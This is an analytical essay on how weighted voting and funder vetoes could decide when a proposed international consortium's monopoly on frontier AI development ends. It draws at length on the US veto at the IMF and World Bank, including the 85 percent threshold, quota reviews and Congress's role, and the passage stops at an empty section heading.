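# Weighted voting and funder vetoes in ending an international AI monopoly

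## The exclusive AI consortium and the vote that would end its exclusivity

An exclusive AI consortium is a proposed kind of international organisation. Several governments would own or oversee it, and it alone would have the right to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Its member states would make it exclusive by forbidding everyone else, including companies and government laboratories, from building AI above a set level of capability or compute (the computing power used to train and run AI).

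Advocates propose exclusivity as a safety measure, and some want it only for a limited period. Someone would then have to decide when other developers may return. International bodies that spend large sums often give more votes to members that pay more. A consortium built on that model would give its largest funders the most votes on when to end its monopoly.

### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) gave the first full statement of the idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They proposed a single, highly secure facility for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Only MAGIC could train models with more than a set amount of compute, and they suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). A footnote offers a version with two limits, in which developers would face national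 oversight and audits above the lower limit and a ban "by default" above the higher one. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse prohibited training runs, check one another's enforcement, and deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. AI for narrow tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would remain open to all.

Their case for a monopoly begins with the risk that advanced systems will gain dangerous abilities during training, before an audit of the finished model could catch them. Competition increases this risk, because safer designs take longer to build and perform worse, so the less careful developer wins. A sole developer can take its time. MAGIC would first try to match existing models with systems it could prove safe, then expand their abilities slowly, and stop building if the proof failed. The three authors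 concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised facility.

Hausenloy and colleagues give no allocation of votes and no procedure for amendment. They also don't say how long the moratorium on outside development would last or what condition would end it, and they expressly leave aside the legislative rules that a ban would need. The safety proof governs how far MAGIC itself may go, not whether to let others in. Their remarks on governance cover only the fair distribution of benefits among members and a membership that is broad for the moratorium but narrow for the most advanced research. In his *Time* article *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Miotti added that MAGIC would share breakthroughs with the outside world only once it had shown them to be safe, but he did not say who would judge that either.

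If MAGIC's founding treaty said no more than the 2023 paper, general treaty law would govern its termination. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty ends either under its own provisions or by the consent of all its parties. The smallest member could therefore block termination, just as the United States or China could. Members might not be able to withdraw either, because the convention rules out withdrawal from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Founders who wanted different rules would have to write them into the treaty, and those who expected to provide most of the funding would have an interest in votes weighted by contribution.

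MAGIC is not the only proposal with this gap. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also envisages exclusivity, suggesting that states might permit very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory, with a council taking the key political decisions. Finke thinks writers on limits to AI have paid little attention to how the limits would end because they naturally worked on the restrictions first. Finke also reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. Some have expiry dates and most let a single state leave, but none sets out criteria for declaring that the treaty has achieved its purpose.

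### What would count as opening

Opening means ending the consortium's exclusivity, in law or in practice, so that others may develop frontier AI. At least six acts could do this. They differ in how easily members could undo them, and a treaty might well assign them to different decision-makers.

The simplest way to end the consortium's exclusivity is to amend the treaty and delete the ban on outside development. Members could restore the ban later, but by then outside developers would have trained systems, raised money and gained a strong interest in staying in business.

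Raising the compute limit on outside training, a seemingly technical adjustment, can also end the consortium's exclusivity. Finke distinguishes conditions that relax an agreement from conditions that terminate it, but notes that raising the limit far enough amounts to termination. Whoever sets the limit can therefore open AI development to outsiders, whatever the amendment clause requires. Lowering the limit later would not undo the training that outsiders had done in the meantime.

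The limit also loosens if it is left unchanged, because algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prohibition at the same 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that trend continued for five years, a training run just under the limit would achieve what once took 243 (3⁵) times as much compute. Progress has been uneven, though. By the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, was worth a factor of about seven. Hausenloy and colleagues saw the problem and proposed that MAGIC lower its limit over time. But if each reduction needs a vote, a member with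 enough votes to block it could gradually erode MAGIC's exclusivity by refusing to lower the limit.

Licensing is the easiest form of opening to reverse, because a permit can expire or be revoked. The consortium, or its members, would permit a named company to do a particular training run under inspection. A ban "by default" leaves room for such exceptions, although the MAGIC paper doesn't give anyone the power to grant them.

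Passing the consortium's technology to companies is harder to reverse, because engineers who have learned a method still know it after a contract lapses. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability out of a much smaller model, outsiders who obtained the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. They therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

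Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, is in practice irreversible, because anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Outsiders could then hold what the legal ban on large training runs was meant to keep from them, even with the ban still in force. They could also train the model further, which takes much less compute than training one from scratch. The *Summary* (2026) of the Scher agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the agreement, gives a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for such further training, a tenth of the general limit.

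Dissolving the consortium would allow anyone to develop frontier AI if the moratorium lapsed with it, but would halt all frontier development if the moratorium sat in a separate treaty and survived. States could found a new consortium afterwards, but they would have to reassemble its staff and chips and rebuild trust in it.

MIRI's draft agreement shows most clearly how many different bodies can hold these powers. It would halt frontier training everywhere, led by the United States and China, and has no consortium or other exclusive developer. But its procedures for loosening the rules are much fuller than MAGIC's. A technical body updates the compute limits, and any member of a small executive council, at first just the two leading states, can veto the update. In an emergency, the technical body's director can change key limits alone for up to thirty days. Fundamental amendments need the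 agreement of the whole council. The technical body can also authorise specialised training runs, such as those for medical purposes. A state can leave on twelve months' notice, during which the others may act to strip it of the means to build superintelligence. A consortium that divided its powers in a similar way would gain little from a demanding rule on amendments if a much easier rule governed licences or the release of weights.

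Exclusivity could also end without a vote. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the moratorium to grow out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development. Exclusivity would then depend on those governments being willing to enforce their own bans. If a government that hosted many of the world's AI laboratories stopped enforcing its ban, the other members could outvote it, but that would not change anything inside its borders.

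### Weighted votes, thresholds and blocking shares

In weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, and a member's voting weight is its share of the total. Votes may depend on money. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), for example, outlines a consortium in which votes go with equity. Votes may also depend on something else, such as the compute each member supplies. The threshold is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass, and any threshold above one half is a supermajority.

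A blocking share is a voting weight large enough to stop a proposal. If a member votes against a proposal, it can collect at most 100 percent minus that member's weight, and it fails if this is below the threshold. So a member can block alone when its weight exceeds 100 percent minus the threshold.

| Threshold | Arithmetic | A member blocks alone with | Members who could each do so at once |
|---|---|---|---|
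| One half | 100 − 50 = 50 | more than 50 percent | 1 |
| Two thirds | 100 − 66.7 = 33.3 | more than 33.3 percent | up to 2 |
| 85 percent | 100 − 85 = 15 | more than 15 percent | up to 6 |

(Many bodies ask for *more than* half of the votes, in which case exactly half is enough to block.)

A member with a blocking share of the votes has a de facto veto, even though no text grants it one. The United States has such a veto at the International Monetary Fund, where the biggest decisions need 85 percent of the vote. Smaller members can also block a decision together. Under the same threshold, three members with 6 percent each could do so, since their combined share is 18 percent.

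A higher threshold makes proposals easier to block and harder to pass. With a threshold of one half, a member that can block proposals alone can also pass them alone, or very nearly. At 85 percent, a member with 16 percent of the votes can block any proposal but needs another 69 points from other members to pass one. A founder who feared that exclusivity would end too hastily might therefore ask for a high threshold, but that threshold would also let a single large funder preserve exclusivity after the other members had concluded that it was no longer needed.

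Members of the consortium would have a financial reason to keep it exclusive. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that controllable general-purpose systems could generate "enormous economic value", and members would share in it for as long as nobody else could build such systems. Finke warns that under any agreement to limit AI, companies with money at stake will work to satisfy the formal conditions for relaxing the limits whether or not the danger has passed, while other actors may spend resources to keep the limits in place after development has become safe. Weighting votes by contribution wouldn't create either motive, but it would give the most votes to the members with the most invested, and nobody could tell from the vote count whether a veto was cast out of caution or to protect a return.

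As of December 2026 no such consortium exists, and governments and laboratories are arguing about limits on a field in which many developers compete. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) reports that by October the White House and leading companies had released a voluntary commitment on how to govern frontier systems. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the heads of rival companies agreeing in September that development should slow, though commercial and international competition and President Trump's resistance stood in their way. If governments went further and founded an exclusive consortium, who could preserve or end its exclusivity?

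## How the 85 percent rule gives the United States a veto at the IMF and World Bank

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are short of foreign currency, and the World Bank finances development projects. Both weight votes mainly by contribution and require 85 percent of the vote for their biggest decisions. The United States holds slightly more than 15 percent at each, which gives it a de facto veto over those decisions. Members have raised the threshold since the 1970s as the American share has declined.

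### How contributions become votes

Each IMF member contributes a sum called its quota, whose size the IMF reviews at least every five years. The IMF expresses quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that it creates and distributes to its members. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, regardless of its quota.

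Basic votes once made up a larger share of IMF votes than they do now. Each member had 250, and that number stayed fixed while quotas grew, so their share fell from more than 10 percent until the mid-1970s to barely 2 percent by 2002 (Van Houtven 2002, *Governance of the IMF*). An IMF reform package of 2008 raised the number of basic votes and tied them to a constant share of the total.

Of the 191 members that the IMF lists, the United States is the largest. In 2026 it held 17.42 percent of quotas but only 16.49 percent of votes, and basic votes explain the gap. If basic votes make up a share *b* of the total, then

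voting weight = (1 − *b*) × quota share + *b* ÷ number of members.

The American figures fit a *b* of about 5.5 percent. Multiplying the quota share of 17.42 percent by 0.945 gives 16.46, and an equal split of 5.5 percent among 191 members adds 0.03, for a voting share of 16.49 percent. That is about one and a half points above the 15 percent veto threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022) gives American voting power as 17.43 percent, which is roughly the quota share and overstates the margin.

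The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's main lending arm, has a very similar system. Each member gets one vote per share of capital, plus an equal part of a pool of basic votes that makes up 5.55 percent of the total, according to the World Bank's *IBRD Percentage of Subscription by Country*. The World Bank's *United States* data page put the American share at 16.05 percent of IBRD votes on 1 April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2026), updated in November, gives the United States 15.98 percent of the votes and 16.89 percent of the capital. The brief's 2024 edition gives its voting share in May 2024 as 15.49 percent, less than half a point above the 15 percent veto threshold.

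### How the veto works and what protects it

The other 190 members of the IMF together hold 83.51 percent of the votes, and the other members of the IBRD hold about 84 percent, so neither group can reach 85 percent without the United States. No other country has a blocking share at either institution.

The United States can block a proposal that needs a special majority without voting against it. Joseph Gold, who was the IMF's general counsel, explains in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* (1976) that ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, so abstentions don't count. Special majorities are shares of the total voting power, so abstaining or not replying has the same effect as voting no.

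The United States can also use its veto to keep its veto. For the American share to fall from 16.49 to 15 percent, total votes would have to grow by about a tenth with none of the increase going to the United States. But the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (2011) require an 85 percent majority for any change in quotas, and the IMF cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent. The United States can therefore block a cut in its own quota or an increase in other members' quotas.

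IBRD members have a right to buy their proportionate part of any general increase in capital. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) argues that this right lets any shareholder veto the dilution of its own share. Even an 85 percent majority could not remove the right, because it is one of three provisions in the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* that members can amend only unanimously. The other two are the right to withdraw and the limit on members' liability.

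This protection does not cover the admission of new members. The IMF's Articles leave the terms of admission to the Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, and set no special majority for it. Under the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*, the board therefore decides by a majority of votes cast. Each new member brings its own votes, which reduces every other member's share of the total. The IMF has 191 members and few countries left to admit, but a new AI consortium might begin with a handful of states and admit most of its members later. A founder that wanted to keep a blocking share would need to pay as much attention to the admission rule as to the amendment rule.

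### Which decisions the veto covers

IMF decisions fall into three main classes, according to the majority they require. The examples below of the two higher thresholds come from the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016), and the Congressional Research Service describes the use of simple majorities.

| Threshold | Votes needed to block | Examples |
|---|---|---|
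| Simple majority of votes cast | half of votes cast | approving loans; most policy decisions |
| 70 percent of all votes | more than 30 percent | setting the interest rate on SDRs; setting charges for borrowers; postponing a repayment; suspending a member's voting rights |
| 85 percent of all votes | more than 15 percent | changing quotas; allocating SDRs; selling gold |
| 85 percent of all votes, plus a count of members | more than 15 percent, or enough members | amending the Articles; expelling a member |

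The United States cannot by itself block decisions in the first two classes. Stopping a loan would take half the votes and stopping a change in interest rates would take 30 percent, and it has far less than either. It can veto changes to the size and distribution of the IMF's capital, the creation of reserves, the sale of gold and amendments to the treaty. The World Bank has similar thresholds. Approving a project takes 50 percent of IBRD votes, while amending the Articles takes 85 percent.

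Voting weight may still affect lending. World Bank staff and directors told Vestergaard and Wade that the board rarely votes. The chair listens to the discussion and announces a consensus, but everyone in the room knows how many votes each speaker holds. Mountford (2008) writes in *The Historical Development of IMF Governance* that the IMF's executive board rarely if ever rejects a loan programme that management has negotiated. This kind of influence depends on bargaining, though. If the other members insisted on a formal vote, they could approve a loan despite American opposition, but they could not amend the treaty without American support.

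The division between 70 and 85 percent is less consistent. Gold says that the drafters tended to choose 70 percent for operational matters that were more than routine and 85 percent for matters of greater importance to the monetary system, but that no single explanation covers every choice. Some closely related decisions require different majorities. Changing the method of valuing the SDR takes 70 percent, but changing the principle behind the valuation takes 85. Moving the profits from gold sales into the IMF's general resources takes 70 percent, while spending them on special help for developing countries takes 85.

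An AI consortium with rules on this model could run its laboratories and approve its research budget by simple majority, so no single funder could block its daily work. An amendment to end exclusivity would need the highest majority, so a large funder could block it. The majority needed to change the compute limit for outside developers would depend on how the treaty classed the limit. If it was classed as a technical method, 70 percent or even a simple majority might be enough, but if it was classed as a principle, the funder could veto the change too. That drafting choice might attract little attention when the founders made it.

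### The count of members, and blocking by groups

The IMF's Board of Governors must first approve a proposed amendment to the Articles by a simple majority. The members then decide, each under its own constitution, whether to accept it. The United States can lose the first vote and still block the amendment at the second stage, where the threshold is 85 percent.

Three fifths of the members must also accept the amendment, whatever their voting weight, which today means 115 of 191. If 77 members refuse, the amendment fails, even if they are the smallest countries in the organisation. The IBRD applies the same double majority to its 189 members, so 114 must accept. The membership requirement protects small states from a few large contributors, but it does not weaken the United States' veto. An amendment must meet both requirements, so the United States can block one that the other 190 IMF members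 support.

Gold points out that a group of smaller members can also use the weighted test, whether or not it is formally organised. By Van Houtven's figures, developing countries held around 40 percent of IMF votes on average from the late 1970s to 2002, and in 1994 they used their combined weight to stop a proposal for distributing SDRs. At the IBRD, Japan, China and Germany together subscribe 17.6 percent of the capital, which gives them about 16.7 percent of the vote after adjusting for basic votes. Those three could therefore block an amendment if they voted together.

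A group veto is harder to use than a single member's veto because the group's members must first agree. Supporters of a proposal can try to win over one of them with concessions, and that defection may bring the group below 15 percent. A single member with 16 percent can block the proposal alone, so supporters must satisfy that member or give up.

### How 80 percent became 85

The 85 percent threshold was originally a European demand. During the 1966 and 1967 negotiations to create the SDR, the European countries insisted that any allocation should need 85 percent of the vote. Mountford explains that they wanted the members of what is now the European Union to have a veto as a group. Amendments to the IMF's Articles then needed the support of three fifths of members and only 80 percent of the vote, but the United States could block them anyway because it held more than 20 percent.

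After the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s, the members rewrote the Articles to give the IMF more discretion and fewer firm rules. This second amendment, in force from April 1978, added some 39 types of decision to the 18 that already required special majorities. Mountford reads many of the new requirements as safeguards against misuse of the new discretion, with the developing countries, the Europeans and the United States each protecting their own interests. Developing countries, for instance, obtained an 85 percent threshold for setting up a proposed council of ministers that they distrusted, and the members have never set it up.

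The same amendment raised the threshold for future amendments from 80 to 85 percent, which Gold describes as part of a bargain over quotas. Members had agreed to double the share of the major oil exporters, so industrial countries had to give up votes. The United States accepted a cut in its voting weight from 20.75 to 19.96 percent on the understanding that decisions requiring 80 percent, including amendments, would in future require 85. Under the old threshold, 19.96 percent would have been just too small for a veto. Gold adds that even a share slightly above 20 percent would have been unsafe, because new members might have joined and reduced it to below 20.

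The World Bank adopted the 85 percent threshold about a decade after the IMF. *Global Cheapskates*, a Los Angeles Times editorial of August 1986, describes a Japanese demand for another 3.2 percentage points of the Bank's shares. It warned that the United States, which then held about 20 percent, would probably lose its veto over charter amendments if Japan got them. In June 1987, the Bank's governors adopted a resolution that replaced "four-fifths" with "eighty-five percent" in Article VIII, the clause on amendments. The Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series, reprints the resolution in *Overeenkomst betreffende de Internationale Bank voor Herstel en Ontwikkeling* (1987), and its 2009 entry under the same title dates the revised text from 16 February 1989.

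The resolution gives no reason for the change. The IMF's general counsel gave direct testimony that the United States traded votes for a higher threshold at the Fund. The evidence for a similar trade at the World Bank is circumstantial, but the timing and the 1986 dispute strongly suggest one.

The third case is the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. An older provision of the U.S. Code, *Authority to agree to amendments to Articles of Agreement* (2018), authorised the United States to agree to raise the IFC's threshold for capital increases from 75 to 80 percent and its threshold for amendments from 80 to 85. In March 2020, Congress authorised it to agree to a further rise in the threshold for capital increases, to 85 percent, in *Capital increases and amendment to the Articles of Agreement* (2020). The same provision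 let the American governor vote for three issues of new shares, the largest of which converted retained earnings into capital and would give the United States about 3.8 million of 17 million shares, or 22 percent. By April 2026 the United States had 16.96 percent of IFC votes, enough to block a capital increase at the new 85 percent threshold but not at the old 80 percent one.

A founder can keep its veto while its share of the contributions shrinks. The American share of IMF votes has fallen from 20.75 percent in 1976 to 16.49 percent, and the United States can still stop any amendment. Because it already had a veto, the other members needed its consent to redistribute quotas, and it could ask for a higher threshold in return.

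The exchange had a drawback for the United States too. A rival group once needed more than 20 percent of the votes to block an amendment, and now it needs only a little over 15 percent. If the American share fell below 15 percent and the members raised the threshold to 90 percent, any group with slightly more than a tenth of the votes could block an amendment.

The founders of an AI consortium could face the same bargain. Suppose one government starts with 25 percent of the votes and amendments need 80 percent. Other members later pay for more data centres and ask for matching votes, which would reduce the founder's share to 18 percent. If the founder can block the reallocation, it can demand an 85 percent threshold in return for its consent. It would then pay a smaller share of the costs and still be able to block the opening of the monopoly. To prevent this, a treaty that tied votes to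 contributions would also have to specify what happens to the threshold when contributions change.

### The role of Congress

American consent to these decisions often needs an act of Congress. The main provision, section 286c of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, bars the President and any other person or agency from agreeing on behalf of the United States to a change in the American IMF quota, or accepting an amendment to the Articles of the IMF or the IBRD, unless Congress authorises it by law. The same section requires authorisation for buying additional IBRD shares and for lending to either institution. Sales of IMF gold also need authorisation, except where the Treasury Secretary certifies that the IMF needs to return gold to its members or to meet certain financial emergencies. An American governor also needs authorisation to vote for an increase in IBRD capital that would raise the American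 subscription.

The section omits some decisions that need 85 percent, such as expelling a member. But either the administration or Congress can block an amendment, because American acceptance requires both the administration's consent and a law passed by Congress. Since the IMF and the IBRD measure acceptance against total voting power, a bill that never leaves committee has the same effect on an amendment as a formal American refusal.

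Congress can also attach conditions to its consent. In *Approval to sell a limited amount of the Fund's gold*, another section of the U.S. Code, it let the United States vote to sell up to 12,965,649 ounces. The sales had to follow agreed guidelines for avoiding disruption to the gold market, and the Treasury had to consult congressional committees on the use of the proceeds at least thirty days before the vote. A legislature that can set such conditions can bargain with its own government and, through it, with the other members.

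The legislative step takes time even when nobody is strongly opposed. The IBRD's governors approved an amendment to increase basic votes on 30 January 2009. Congress authorised American acceptance on 23 December 2011 (*Acceptance of an amendment to the Articles of Agreement of the Bank*, U.S. Code), and the amended Articles took effect in June 2012.

Other countries have similar requirements. When the IBRD raised its threshold in 1987, the Dutch constitution required parliament to approve the amendment before the Netherlands could accept it, though the Netherlands had far too few votes to block the amendment alone. Congress's approval matters more because the United States has a blocking share. The founders of an AI consortium could set the voting weights and the threshold in their treaty, but each member would decide for itself whose approval its vote required. If the largest funder passed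 a law like section 286c, exclusivity would continue until its legislature acted, even if its government and all the other members favoured opening.

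## What the United States veto has delayed and blocked

Since 1997 the United States has held up four changes at the IMF that needed 85 percent of the vote. The IMF's governors adopted three of them and then waited for Congress. In the fourth case, a quota review that closed in 2020, the American administration opposed an increase and the governors adopted none.

| Change | Adopted | In force | Wait | Effect on voting weights |
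|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment on special drawing rights | September 1997 | August 2009 | almost 12 years | none |
| 2010 reform (14th quota review) | December 2010 | January 2016 | just over 5 years | shift towards emerging economies |
| 15th quota review | no increase; closed February 2020 | – | – | any shift postponed |
| 16th quota review | December 2023 | not by mid-October 2026 | at least 2 years 10 months | almost none |

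### The amendment of 1997 and the reform of 2010

In September 1997 the IMF's Board of Governors approved an amendment for a one-time distribution of special drawing rights (SDRs). Countries that had joined since the last distribution, in 1981, had never received any. To take effect, the amendment needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes. By 2008, 131 members had accepted it, far more than three fifths, but together they held only about 78 percent of the votes. The United States held nearly 17 percent, so the amendment could not take effect without it. Congress passed the necessary law in June 2009, during the financial crisis, and the amendment took effect that August, almost twelve years after the Board approved it. The United States had no position in the IMF to defend by waiting, because the amendment did not change any member's voting weight.

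The 2010 reform, which followed a smaller adjustment in 2008, moved quota shares, and with them votes, to 54 emerging and developing countries. Hallaert explains in *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil*, an article for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, that American officials supported the reform because they hoped more votes would commit Asian governments to the IMF and persuade them to contribute more. The United States was reluctant to increase its own exposure at the time. The officials insisted that the United States keep its veto, so most of the votes came from European members. After both adjustments, the American quota share was still about 17.5 percent, and its voting share had fallen by half a percentage point to 16.5 percent.

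The American administration had obtained a reform on its own terms, yet the reform took more than five years to come into force. Hallaert calls this the longest such delay in the IMF's history and attributes it to Congress. Ranck and Smith write for the Bretton Woods Committee, an American group that supports the IMF and the World Bank. Their *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* says that the executive and Congress struggled for five years to agree on the package and accompanying reforms. On 17 December 2015, the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* still proposed giving members another six months to consent. The reform took effect in January 2016.

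### The 15th review, which ended without an increase

Because a member must consent to any change in its quota, the IMF rarely takes votes away from a country directly. Instead, members agree on a general quota increase and give underrepresented countries a more than proportional share, so votes can't be redistributed this way without an increase.

China had the most to gain from the 15th review. By Hallaert's figures, it held 6.4 percent of quotas, while the IMF's formula, a non-binding guide for negotiations, implied 12.9 percent. China's share of the world economy was 15 percent. Members had planned to begin the review early and finish it by January 2014, but it closed in February 2020 with no quota increase because the United States refused to support one. David Malpass, then an under secretary at the US Treasury, had told a congressional subcommittee in 2018 that the IMF had "ample resources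 to achieve its mission".

The governors left realignment to the 16th review. That review increased quotas but did not realign them, so the distribution of IMF votes in December 2026 still follows a deal members struck in December 2010.

### The 16th review in numbers

The governors adopted the 16th review on 15 December 2023. It would raise every member's quota by 50 percent and cut back the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a standing credit line from 40 lenders. According to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, total quotas would rise from 476.4 billion to about 715.7 billion SDRs. Because every quota grows by the same percentage, relative voting weights barely change and the United States keeps its veto. The governors needed 85 percent of the votes to adopt the increase, so the American governor must have supported it.

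Adoption did not raise anyone's quota, however. Members holding 85 percent of all quotas, as these stood on 7 November 2023, must first consent in writing to their own increases. This test counts quotas and not votes, so the relevant American share is 17.42 percent, a little more than its voting weight. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) gives the position on 29 October 2025:

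| Members | Share of quotas |
|---|---|
| 132 that had consented | 72.78 percent |
| 58 others that had not consented | 9.80 percent |
| United States | 17.42 percent |

(The IMF reports the last two rows as a single figure, 27.22 percent for 59 members. Subtracting the American share gives 9.80.)

If every member except the United States had consented, the total would have been 72.78 + 9.80 = 82.58 percent, 2.42 points short of the required 85. The highest total actually possible without the United States was lower, because Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela were unable to consent at that stage. American consent would have raised the total to 90.20 percent without any of the 58 other members that had not consented. The 132 members that had consented included China, Japan and Germany, as well as both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel.

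The cut in the credit line separately needs the consent of lenders that provide 90 percent of the credit, and quotas cannot rise without it. By the same date, 38 of the 40 lenders, which provide 83.90 percent of the credit, had agreed. The United States was one of the two that had not. Japan provides 18.39 percent of the credit, so it could also have blocked the package alone, but it had consented to both parts.

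Members originally had until 15 November 2024. By May 2026 the IMF's Executive Board had granted four six-month extensions, described in IMF papers from March 2025, May 2025, November 2025 and May 2026. The fourth ran out on 15 November 2026. A fifth is unconfirmed but likely, given the Board's past practice. The IMF notes that under the 14th review, the Board approved six-month extensions from 2011 to 2019 and one-year extensions after that. It kept extending the deadline long after the reform was in force, for members that had not yet taken up their increases.

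The Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could not have prevented an extension alone. It also had no reason to try. A deadline puts pressure on whoever stands to lose when it passes. If this one had lapsed, the 132 would have lost an agreement they wanted, while the United States would have kept its quota, votes and veto. The supporters extended the deadline to save their own consents, which also let the United States wait without losing anything.

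The IMF's finances put little pressure on the United States either. In October 2025 the IMF described itself as "adequately resourced", because most of the governments and central banks providing it with temporary loans had agreed to extend them until the quota increase took effect. Six lenders had not yet ratified their extensions, which temporarily reduced the IMF's lending capacity by about 2 percent.

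The administration first asked Congress to approve the quota increase in its budget request for fiscal 2026. The appropriations bill that passed in early March 2026 left the increase out, as Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters, and the administration repeated the request for fiscal 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Hill of Arkansas offered in June, would let the United States consent to an increase of about 41.5 billion SDRs, half of its present quota, but only to the extent that an appropriations act had provided for it in advance. On 14 October, a month before the deadline, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure congressional approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

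### Why the United States held back

No single motive fits all four cases. Hallaert argues by elimination that the United States blocked the 15th review largely to keep China from gaining votes. The official reason was that the IMF had enough money, but members planned to offset the quota increase by borrowing less, so the IMF's total resources need not have grown. Hallaert rules out fear of losing the veto because members can design an increase that preserves it. He also rules out reluctance to pay because the United States supported doubling the NAB, which increased its own exposure to the IMF.

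This argument depends on a complete list of alternative explanations, and Hallaert's own article suggests another. The United States and Japan already held a veto as the NAB's largest lenders, and the deal that doubled the NAB extended that veto to the IMF's use of bilateral loans in a crisis. China provides such loans, while the United States does not. An American administration might have preferred borrowed money to quotas because of this additional veto over its use, even if China had already had all the votes that the formula implied. The two motives are compatible, and a wish to contain China remains a plausible explanation for the 15th review.

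The other cases fit it less well. China stood to gain no votes from the 1997 amendment. The American administration negotiated the 2010 reform knowing that it would increase China's share, and the 16th review leaves that share unchanged. Congress also took almost three years to approve the World Bank's amendment on basic votes, which favoured the Bank's smallest members.

Rivalry with a rising economy doesn't always lead to a United States veto. In the late 1980s American politicians complained about Japan's trade practices much as they later complained about China's, and Japan was asking for a larger IMF quota. In May 1990 the G7 governments agreed to give Japan the same quota as Germany. Britain, which had offered to supply half of Japan's gain from its own share, dropped to the same share as France. Japan still got less than the IMF's quota formula implied, but the United States did not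 block the deal.

Some members of Congress openly oppose giving China more votes at the IMF. In April, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a committee text with a section on opposing any increase in China's voting power there. A committee voted 32 to 20 to send the *Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026* to the full House, according to the legislation-tracking site Congress Docket (2026). The bill would require American representatives to oppose quota increases for countries with certain exchange-rate practices. When the committee reported it in June, its title had become the *China Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026*.

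It is harder to show that this opposition has delayed the 16th review. Lawder points out a possible link, because the 2023 agreement included a pledge to work out a new quota formula that would give large emerging economies, including China, more votes. A legislator might refuse a harmless increase to avoid that next step. But Hill's amendment combines hostility to China with approval of the increase. It would require American representatives to oppose a larger weight for the Chinese currency in the basket that determines the value of the SDR, unless the Treasury reported that China met requirements on exchange rates and on debt relief for poor countries. Hill, at least, seems to treat limits on China as a condition for approving the increase rather than a reason to refuse it.

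Debevoise and Bombassaro (2026), in *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions*, say that the fiscal 2026 request failed largely because official bodies disagreed about its cost. The Treasury counts no budget cost for a quota payment because it regards the payment as an exchange of assets, in which the United States receives an interest-bearing claim on the IMF. The Congressional Budget Office does count a cost, and Ranck and Smith explain that under spending caps any cost competes with the administration's other requests.

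Both pairs of writers publish through the Bretton Woods Committee, which supports the increase and so has some reason to present the obstacle as technical. Their account can soon be checked, because the Congressional Budget Office lowered its estimate early in 2026, and the fiscal 2027 request should pass more easily if accounting was the main obstacle. Congress has also settled the same dispute twice before, in 2015 for the 2010 reform and in 2020, when the pandemic had made the IMF's lending capacity urgent. It had passed the 1997 amendment in a crisis too. Legislative inertia therefore fairly describes the long waits, if it includes the low priority Congress gives the IMF outside a crisis.

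The American claim that the IMF has enough money is reasonable, and the IMF agrees with it. But it is a poor argument against the 16th review, because the review mainly replaces borrowed money with permanent quotas. Bessent said in the same October statement that resources were sufficient and that he wanted the increase approved.

The claim about resources could matter more in the next review. Bessent also said that future reviews should be based on the IMF's need for resources, and that any realignment should follow a new formula. If members may raise quotas only when the IMF needs money, a judgment that it has enough also rules out redistributing votes. The choice of formula also affects the United States' own veto. Hallaert calculates that the present formula would give the country a quota share almost 3 percentage points below its actual one, which is too low for a veto. He is right that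 members can design any one increase to protect the veto, but that would become harder the more closely quotas followed the present formula.

Other members had reasons to welcome the American refusal in 2020. Mark Sobel, a former American director at the IMF, wrote that European and Japanese representatives "couldn't be happier" with an outcome that protected their outsized voting shares. Japan stayed a tenth of a percentage point ahead of China. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together kept about 3.3 percentage points more than the formula implied. These governments could let the United States take the blame, so nobody can tell how many would have voted for a realignment if the United States had allowed one.

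### From quota reviews to a vote on opening

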